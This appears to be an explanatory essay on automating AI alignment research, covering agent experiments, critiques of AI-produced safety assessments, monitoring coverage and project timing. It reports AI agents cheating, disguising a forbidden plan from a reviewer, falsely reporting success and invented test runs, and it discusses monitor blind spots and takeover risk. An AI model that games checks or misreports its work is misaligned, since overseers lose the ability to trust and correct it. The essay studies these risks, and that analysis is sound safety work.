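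For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Teams of 12 agents later reduced all ten failures together on models of 32 and 72 billion parameters, but didn't eliminate the bad behaviour. In two runs on sycophancy, for example, the full system closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

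The agents beat 28 human researchers, but the comparison favored the agents. Each person submitted an idea without being able to test and improve it, while the agents' result is the best of about 150 scored attempts, some of which scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues treat the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine.

They also started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Starting from a human idea made no difference. The agents therefore didn't need an expert to choose a starting point, but they may still have relied on human ideas, because every run began with a survey of published research, nearly all of it presumably by people.

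The closest thing to the full plan was a smaller experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5 helped align a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of 2,400 training examples that brought the model's score on a behavioural audit to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The scores are close for so little data, but the early version had already had some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 had used the same kind of audit to choose between its attempts. Anthropic notes that such audits are only proxies for real-world behaviour, and that nobody tested whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

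In both experiments, people had already chosen the problem and decided how to measure progress. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested models on work that includes more of those choices, such as planning a research project. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% against the standard Epoch sets for its staff. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) put Fable 5.2 at about 82%. But none of the six models in the November test reached the staff standard on any task. When doing research, they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the important findings.

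A rise from 65% to 82% in one month suggests that this weakness may not last. Anthropic also thinks that agents could make up for poor judgement by trying many ideas cheaply, as they did on the weak-teacher problem. That works only when there is a reliable way to tell good ideas from bad ones.

### How honest research could still mislead

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that the plan could end in disaster even if the AI researchers have no wish to deceive anyone. Three of them work with Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, at the UK government's AI Security Institute. At each step of the plan, people need an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of how likely it is that the next AI is scheming. The estimate has to be accurate as well as reassuring. Bowkis and colleagues think it could easily be reassuring and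 wrong, for four reasons:

1. Making the assessment involves fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is unreliable.
2. The mistakes in AI research will mostly be ones that reviewers miss.
3. Separate pieces of evidence will share hidden weaknesses, so they will look stronger together than they are.
4. Nobody can safely find out by using the AI and seeing what happens.

Some **fuzzy tasks**, which lack a clear test of success, are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. The dangerous ones are those where competent judges can all make the same mistake, as nineteenth-century physicists did when they thought a substance called the aether carried light. An example in safety research is deciding how much researchers can infer about a much more capable model from an honesty test on today's models.

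Neither Anthropic experiment shows that AI can do such tasks, because the researchers deliberately chose problems whose results could be scored. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit, citing Bowkis and colleagues. The disappointing test on Sonnet 4 is a small example of the difficulty. One method had recovered 0.78 of the gap, but somebody still had to judge what that meant for a production model, and the score was a poor predictor.

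The experiments do show that researchers can turn part of a fuzzy question, such as whether a model is deceptive, into a clear one. The agents could work on the part that a benchmark measures. Carlsmith expects much alignment research to be like this, or at least to resemble biology or physics, where people have judged research fairly well. But he too thinks a safety case is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine the different kinds of evidence. His optimism about experiments therefore doesn't resolve Bowkis and colleagues' worry about the final assessment.

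**Mistakes that reviewers miss** become a larger share of the total when developers train AI on human approval. Suppose an AI's research contains 100 mistakes, and reviewers would notice 80 of them. Training removes 72 of those 80 but none of the other 20. Reviewers then catch 8 of the remaining 28, or 29%, down from 80%. The same 20 mistakes get through as before, but training does harm if the cleaner work makes reviewers trust it more, or if training also teaches the AI to make its mistakes convincing.

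AI may also make mistakes that a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", so the model can see that it is being tested. They also cite findings that, when a coding task was impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. People could easily catch these failures because they knew the tasks had no solution.

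The evidence from Anthropic's agents is both reassuring and worrying. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent just resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. In eight, though, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer that had to approve it. One noted that it could "defend it as a generic pressure pattern" if it varied the wording. None of these eight attempts reached the top three for the failure it addressed. But the count of 39 includes only the cheating that the monitor found, and Chen and colleagues say that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

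People could also follow the agents' work, at least for now. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' methods than it would have taken to invent them, as Leike had hoped. They expect the methods to become harder to follow if developers reward agents only for results.

**Shared weaknesses** matter because a company will combine many studies into one judgement. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the next AI is scheming, and ten studies all conclude that it isn't. Each study would always clear an honest AI, but would also clear a scheming one half the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that the AI is scheming falls to about 1 in 4,100. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption and would clear any AI, it falls only to about 1 in 41, which is a hundred times higher. Another hundred studies built on that assumption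 would hardly lower it.

The agents tended to produce similar ideas. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, they quickly settled on a few similar ideas unless each one had a different starting point. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, 98% of the methods for sycophancy used one basic approach, and so did 95% of those for power-seeking. The monitor that looked for cheating was another copy of the model that did the research, so the two could well have had the same blind spots.

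It is less clear that agents are worse than people in this respect. Chen and colleagues attribute much of the similarity to the published research that the agents read, which human researchers read too. An AI judge scored the novelty of the agents' winning methods at 39 out of 100 for sycophancy and 42 for power-seeking, compared with 36 and 41 for the human ideas. Giving agents different starting points also helped Wen's team a good deal, and doing that is easier than changing how people in a field think.

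**The lack of safe feedback** makes the other problems much more serious. Scientists have recovered from many bad judgements because later experiments exposed them. In Anthropic's experiments a mistake did little harm, and the researchers learned that a method didn't help Sonnet 4 before anyone depended on it. They couldn't safely test in the same way whether a very powerful AI will behave well once it has a chance to do serious harm.

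This premise seems too strong for safety research as a whole. Many kinds of misbehaviour show up in small ways first, as when Claude models learned to guess passwords, and developers can correct them. The premise is much more convincing for an AI that behaves well until the stakes are high. The plan addresses this case by making each new generation only slightly more capable than the last, so that what people learned about one still applies to the next, but nobody knows how small the steps would have to be.

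### Training agents for work that nobody can grade

If iteration can't correct the mistakes, agents have to do fuzzy tasks well the first time. Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways to train agents to do this.

One approach relies on generalisation. Developers train an agent on a task they can grade and hope that the skill carries over to a similar but harder one. For example, they might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, and then ask it to design a better test. But nobody can tell whether the skill has carried over without a way to judge the new test. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent will have learned to predict the wrong thing. Developers would need either a theory that predicts when skills carry over or a better way to judge the harder task.

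Wen and colleagues studied how weak teachers can train strong students. Anthropic says it chose this problem partly because a good method might also work for teaching fuzzy tasks. But Wen and colleagues' methods carried over unevenly even between chat, mathematics and code, where the researchers had correct answers to check against. That is a bad sign for relying on generalisation to tasks without such answers.

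Scalable oversight, the other approach, improves people's judgement. A hard question might break down into smaller ones that people can answer, or two AI systems might debate it until the answer depends on a single point. Bowkis and colleagues see two gaps in existing proposals. Some of the smaller questions will still be fuzzy, such as how much one experiment should count, and nobody yet knows how to properly combine the answers, which will be probabilities with shared weaknesses. Breaking up a question helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but Carlsmith doubts that this always gets very far. He thinks a large team of untrained people would struggle to assess new work in string theory, however finely it was divided.

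Researchers can test both approaches before crunch time. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research projects that have finished, so that people know how they turned out, but too recently for a model to have seen them in training. Another option is to ask laypeople questions that only an expert can answer, and see whether they do better with AI help. A third is to have one team plant errors in a body of research while another tries to find them.

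Commercial pressure may also help. Carlsmith notes that companies also need to judge AI's work on business strategy and drug discovery, so they have good reason to solve much of this problem anyway. He worries that they might solve it too late to help with alignment.

### When AI checks the work too

All of this assumes that people have time to check the AI's work. In the high estimate of AI labour at crunch time, AI adds 21,600 researcher-years of safety research over two years. If checking takes a tenth as long as doing the work, people would need 2,160 researcher-years to check it. Even if the 600 or so technical safety researchers of 2025 did nothing else for those two years, they would have only 1,200 researcher-years, enough to check little more than half. In the middle estimate, they could check everything in about a tenth of their time.

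AI companies already leave most monitoring of their agents to AI. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from Anthropic's figures that its monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week and that people read about 50 of the flagged records, or at most one in a million of all records. At OpenAI, between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 records of agents' coding work received further review.

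These figures cover monitoring for harmful behaviour, not whether people read the research. Someone who asks an agent to run an experiment will normally look at the result, but she will mostly see the agent's own account of what it did. That account can be false. For example, an early version of Mythos 5.1 reported test runs that it had never made.

Pistillo and colleagues divide the handoff to AI into the work, the review of that work, and decisions. They expect people to hand over review soon after the work, because human reviewers slow everything down once the rest is automatic. Carlsmith points out that expert-level AI researchers don't make a full handoff necessary. The research could go ahead at full speed while people read along and stepped in when they saw a problem. This would be a safeguard only if they saw the problem before the next generation of AI was built on the flawed research.

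Having AI review AI's work removes the shortage of time, but it brings back the problem of shared blind spots. In the November tests, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people, a bias that makes them worse reviewers. Using a different company's model might help, though models trained on similar data may still miss the same things.

People could instead read a small random sample. If one record in a hundred contains a serious fault, someone who reads 500 records has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one with the fault. If the fault occurs in one record in 100,000, the chance is about 0.5%. A company would learn a lot from sampling about how its agents usually behave, but very little about rare failures. Sampling also works only for faults that a reader can recognise.

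People still make the important decisions, such as whether to release a model. But according to Pistillo and colleagues, AI agents already help create the tests, and filter and summarise the results before people see them. A manager can therefore have the final say over a release without having an independent way to tell whether the safety assessment is right.

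## Which work to do first and which to leave for AI assistants

Some safety work has to come before people rely on AI researchers, because they will use it to decide how far to trust the AI's results. Much of the rest may be cheaper to leave until AI can help. Two questions can tell a researcher which kind of project she has:

- Will AI soon do this work much faster than people can do it now?
- Will people need the result before they can use that AI safely?

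A project can wait if AI is likely to take over much of the work and people can use the first AI researchers safely without it. This test comes from a safety researcher who worried that it was the wrong time for their own work on interpretability and on detecting unusual activity inside models, because that work probably met both conditions.

| | People need it before they can safely use AI researchers | People can safely use AI researchers without it |
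|---|---|---|
| AI will soon do it much faster | Do it now, with AI help. Example: checking whether a company's monitors catch a team playing a misaligned AI | Leave it. Example: trying different activation functions in a sparse autoencoder |
| AI will be slow to take it over | Do it first. Example: deciding what evidence would show that a model isn't scheming | Start now if it will take many years. Example: decision theory for advanced AI |

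Testing monitors involves a lot of engineering, so AI will probably speed it up before most other safety work. But the testing can't wait, because a company that left it to future agents would have to run those agents under untested monitors.

Hobbhahn (2025), in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, says people could soon hand AI experiments that need labour more than ideas, such as trying different activation functions in a sparse autoencoder (the functions that decide which features count as active). Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, thinks AI will be slow to take over deciding what a safety case about scheming has to show. Decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, is also hard to automate, but researchers can use AI agents to run experiments without finishing it first.

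These questions suit individual projects better than whole fields. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* rates interpretability at 5.53 out of 10 for how easily AI could speed it up, but that average covers very different kinds of work. Hobbhahn expects a completely new approach to interpretability to be harder to automate than the typical capability project.

### A 12-month project that AI will cut to two

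Suppose that a project would take a researcher 12 months by hand, and that in eight months' time AI will be able to cut it to two. *Postponing research can sometimes be the optimal decision* gives a rule for such cases. Waiting is better if

time until the tool arrives + time the project takes with it < time until people will use the result

Here the left side is 8 + 2 = 10 months. If nobody will use the result for a year, she should wait. The project then takes 2 months of her time instead of 12.

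She could also start now and let AI finish. After eight months she would have done two thirds of the work by hand, and AI would cut the remaining four months of work to about three weeks. She would finish after 8.7 months instead of ten.

This matters if something else depends on the result. Suppose colleagues can't begin their own project until she finishes. Starting now gets them the result 1.3 months sooner but takes 6.7 more months of her time, or five extra months for each month gained. The early start is worthwhile if a month's delay would waste more than five months of her colleagues' work, for example because six of them would have nothing useful to do. In general, if AI will make a project *k* times faster, each month gained takes *k* − 1 extra months of work, so a larger speedup makes an early start harder to justify.

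All this assumes that her forecast is right. The table shows when she would finish if it isn't.

| What happens | Start now, let AI finish | Wait for AI |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast is right | Month 8.7 | Month 10 |
| AI arrives six months early | Month 3.7 | Month 4 |
| AI arrives on time but only halves the project | Month 10 | Month 14 |
| AI arrives a year late | Month 12 | Month 22 |

She loses almost no time by waiting if AI arrives early, but she loses ten months if it arrives late. She can limit that loss by working out the last date on which she could start by hand and still finish on time. If people need the result in 18 months, that date is six months away. She can do something else until then, and start by hand if the AI still hasn't arrived. If it then arrives in month eight, as forecast, the project will have taken 3.7 months of her time instead of two. She spends the extra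 1.7 months to make sure she would still finish on time if the AI came late.

Forecasts of AI research ability change quickly enough to make such insurance worth having. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raises its author's estimate of the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

### Hard problems that people can turn into easier ones

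The four combinations leave out an especially valuable kind of project, where human work could turn a problem that is hard for AI now into one that AI can finish. A reply to *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* lists these projects separately among the work to do before crunch time, and estimates that the conversion might take a few years of hard work.

Defining a good explanation in interpretability is a good example of work to do first. An AI can produce thousands of explanations of what a network is doing, but someone has to decide how to judge them. Causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, is one way to test them. Suppose the explanation is that part of a network responds only to the first word of a sentence. Researchers replace that part's activity with its activity on a different sentence that has the same first word. If the explanation is right, the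 network should behave as before. Once people accept a test like this, AI can search for explanations that pass it.

A mistake in the definition of a good explanation would spread to everything the AI produced. An explanation can pass causal scrubbing while being wrong, for example if two of its errors cancel out, and agents that search for high scores are likely to find such explanations. The definition is therefore worth a lot of human time, even if AI could run the search tomorrow.

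The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano returned to lead in 2026, has a different goal. According to *Heuristic explanations*, ARC wants methods that predict a network's outputs by reasoning about how the network works, at least as accurately as people could by running it on a sample of inputs. Sampling tends to miss rare failures, but an explanation of what triggers such a failure might reveal the risk without anyone having to find an input that causes it.

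This target gives people and AI a score to improve. ARC has launched a public contest in which entrants try to beat its estimation methods on neural networks with random parameters. Real models are much harder because training gives them structure that random networks lack.

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano explains why he doesn't want to leave this work for later. He thinks there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will stop working before AI is broadly superhuman. People might then gain some months or years by slowing down, but would spend much of that time on emergencies. AI assistants might still be poor at new concepts, and people might not understand their proposals quickly enough to trust them. He also doubts that researchers would learn much about how to replace existing methods by watching them fail, which directly answers the argument from nearsightedness.

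Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. He estimates that its work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. But if the approach is going to fail, he expects a good chance of finding out within a year. ARC is doing this research now while also hiring someone to automate as much of it as possible.

### Unfinished theories for AI to complete

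In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Vladimir Nesov argues that theoretical projects that would take people decades can still be worth working on when the deadline is short. People could give even a very incomplete theory to AIs that do research later, as a direction to pursue. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AIs' own judgement about what to study. He thinks this applies especially to decision theory and to agent foundations, which tries to describe mathematically what it means for a system to have beliefs and goals.

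The AIs doing the research would still have to take up the theory, so Nikola Jurkovic advised theorists to earn credibility with the leaders of AI companies. John Wentworth thought company leaders would matter much less, because several companies have models of similar quality and at least one will probably sell access. He thought theorists could then run the AIs themselves and should learn how.

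Others doubted that outsiders could keep up. Companies might keep most of their computing power for their own research, or stop selling their best models for fear of misuse. Thane Ruthenis pointed out that if progress speeds up enough, a model 90 days behind the best could be as inferior to it as GPT-2 was to GPT-4. Wentworth's answer works best for theory that needs little computing power and can be done with a slightly older model.

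Charbel-Raphaël, another commenter, thought that short timelines still cut the value of such research about tenfold. Theory takes time away from monitoring and policy, and a mistaken theory could send the AI researchers in the wrong direction. Nesov's argument shows that unfinished work keeps some value, but not that it is better than the alternatives. The argument is most convincing when a theorist can write down what would count as progress, so that whoever takes over can tell whether the direction was wrong.

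### If mathematics becomes cheap first

A related argument is that AI will speed up mathematics before it speeds up AI research, and that this will help safety more than capabilities. Developers can make AI more capable by trying many things and keeping whatever works, but a safety method may have to work every time, so proofs are more useful for safety. In May 2026, proponents of this argument predicted nearly superhuman mathematical AI by early 2027, followed by a period in which the ability to verify AI systems would grow faster than the ability to build them.

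In March, Africa tentatively estimated the opposite order, with AI automating well-specified mathematics 6 to 12 months later than experimental machine learning. Results since then favour the view that mathematics will come first. Putera quotes an account of Claude writing the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems on the way. Mathematicians already had a proof from the 1990s, so this shows how easy checking has become rather than how inventive AI is. But AI is also proving new theorems. According to *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, amateurs are now getting proofs from AI that could have made a mathematician's career.

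Proofs that are easy to produce help only if someone can state the safety problem mathematically. In the same discussion, mathematicians who had looked at open problems in alignment found many of them ill-defined or too hard. One contributor had used Claude and GPT to write more than 100 pages of open problems for mathematicians, but people still have to work out which of them matter for safety. Ruthenis notes that AI produced a result as big as the one on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, before it produced even a small conceptual insight.

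Africa thinks the same step, turning a vague worry into a precise question, is the main bottleneck in alignment research. He expected AI to make people perhaps twice as fast at it, with no larger jump before late 2027, though he admitted there was hardly any data. Quick proofs could help somewhat more than that, because a theorist could propose a definition in the morning and learn by the afternoon that it has an absurd consequence. Better theory could also help developers train more capable models, which would weaken the claim that safety gains most.

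If the argument is right, a researcher should put off long proofs and work on definitions now.

### Preparing for each new model

Hobbhahn wants people to start automating safety work now. He distinguishes automating a procedure that people have already designed, such as testing a model for bad behaviour, from automating research, which includes coming up with the ideas. He thinks current AI is good enough for many procedures but doubts it is good enough for research.

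His aim is a pipeline that improves as soon as somebody plugs in a better model. For monitoring, it would work roughly like this:

1. Before the new model arrives, researchers build tests for whether it hides its abilities, whether it would collude with the model it monitors, and whether it is badly misaligned.
2. When it arrives, they run those tests.
3. If it passes, they use it as a monitor, or let it attack the existing monitors to find their weaknesses.

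The order of the work matters. For example, if a model can recognise tests, researchers need to deal with that before they can learn much from testing its alignment.

For research, Hobbhahn recommends preparing measures of success and lists of well-specified projects. A researcher in a field that AI will soon transform might spend much of her time writing proposals instead of carrying them out. Planning ahead this way suits a field with many separate experiments better than one where each step depends on the last.

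He expects later AI systems to make nearly all of this preparation obsolete. He still thinks it is worthwhile, because a head start of a few months would let people use each model to make the next one safer. Critics worry that the plan will automate experiments while theory falls behind, so that companies build much more powerful AI without knowing whether their methods will still work. That concern justifies working on theory as well, but it is a poor reason to delay the pipelines.

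People can use pipelines like these without giving AI the whole problem. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind sees using AI for research help as similar to hiring. More help gets more work done, but the employer has to watch for recruits whose work only looks good.

### Work that has to happen before help arrives

A researcher should also ask whether it will be too late to use the result by the time AI can produce it. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, discuss this question for a wider set of problems, including war, concentration of power and the settlement of space. They accept that people should leave some work to superintelligence. For instance, if AI is about to transform drug discovery, searching for new drugs without it helps only until then. But they describe several situations where waiting would be a mistake.

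Some problems will arise before AI is capable enough to help solve them. For example, a small group could use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country, and would then control any superintelligence that might have helped stop them. Other problems will arise later but have to be addressed early, before the chance passes. Governments are already setting rules for autonomous weapons, and those rules may last. Building new institutions and training people also takes years, and AI might not speed this up much. Hobbhahn similarly argues that physical security, working habits and managers' support for safety are slow to change at AI companies.

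Some agreements may also be possible only while people don't know who will benefit. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power that superintelligence brings to a 20% chance of having all of it. They could sign such a deal now, but whoever won the race would have no reason to sign it afterwards. AI companies might likewise find it easier to promise a share of their AI labour to safety research before one of them has a clear lead.

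MacAskill and Moorhouse add that early work can make AI assistance available sooner. People can collect the data an AI would need to learn a particular skill, or prepare government offices to use AI securely. They think that when progress is very fast, even a few months could determine whether that assistance comes before the problem.

### Why leaving work until the end is no reason to hurry

In *"Endgame safety" for AGI*, Steven Byrnes rejects the argument that if the most important safety work will happen in the last stage before AGI, that stage should come sooner. He argues that it will come anyway, so people can do the late work then, and that bringing it forward by five years has the same effect as having every safety researcher sleep for five years. He also points out that early safety results can influence which kind of AI companies build, and that once one design is nearly finished,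 a safer one would have little chance of catching up.

Byrnes takes another version of the argument more seriously. If companies build powerful AI sooner, they may have less spare computing power to run it on, so its abilities might grow more slowly and leave more time for safety work. But he doubts this because nobody knows what will limit progress at that point, and he thinks existing computers may already be powerful enough for a fast takeoff.

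One reader gave a different reason to hurry. In early 2023, perhaps one in three leading AI companies was focused on safety, so a third of AI research labour might have gone to safety. If five more companies caught up within two years and cared less about safety, that share would fall to an eighth. Avoiding the fall would mean about 2.7 times as much AI safety labour. In the middle estimate of AI labour at crunch time, this would add 1,000 researcher-years to the existing 600, but hurrying by two years would lose about 1,200 researcher-years of human work at the field's 2025 size. In the high estimate, the gain would be far larger than the loss. The argument for hurrying therefore depends on AI doing a lot of good safety research, and on people being ready to use it two years sooner.

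### Keeping a mixture of projects

The researcher who proposed the two questions didn't think people should follow the answers strictly. People rarely find good concepts just by thinking. Someone looking for a definition of a good explanation needs to try explaining real networks, even if AI will soon be better at it. But she would run different experiments from someone who wanted a complete account of one network, and she could stop once she knew whether her definition worked. Doing a job by hand also teaches people what to ask for when they automate it.

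The other reason is that forecasts of which research AI will automate first are unreliable, as the surprise about mathematics shows. Judging a project's timing isn't easy even afterwards. One safety researcher reviewed five papers from 2024 and concluded that about half were badly timed. One of the badly timed papers reported a contest in attacking and defending language models that soon went out of date. A well-timed paper showed how to control a model's refusals by changing its internal activity, and other researchers quickly built on it.

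A simple calculation shows how much an uncertain forecast should change what people work on. Suppose ten researchers can work on experiments or definitions, and AI will soon do one of the two so easily that human work on it will have been wasted. If each doubling of human work on the other adds the same value, the best split matches the probabilities. With a 70% chance that AI takes over experiments first, seven people should work on definitions and three on experiments. If all ten worked on definitions, there would be a 30% chance that AI would take over definitions instead and nobody would have worked on experiments.
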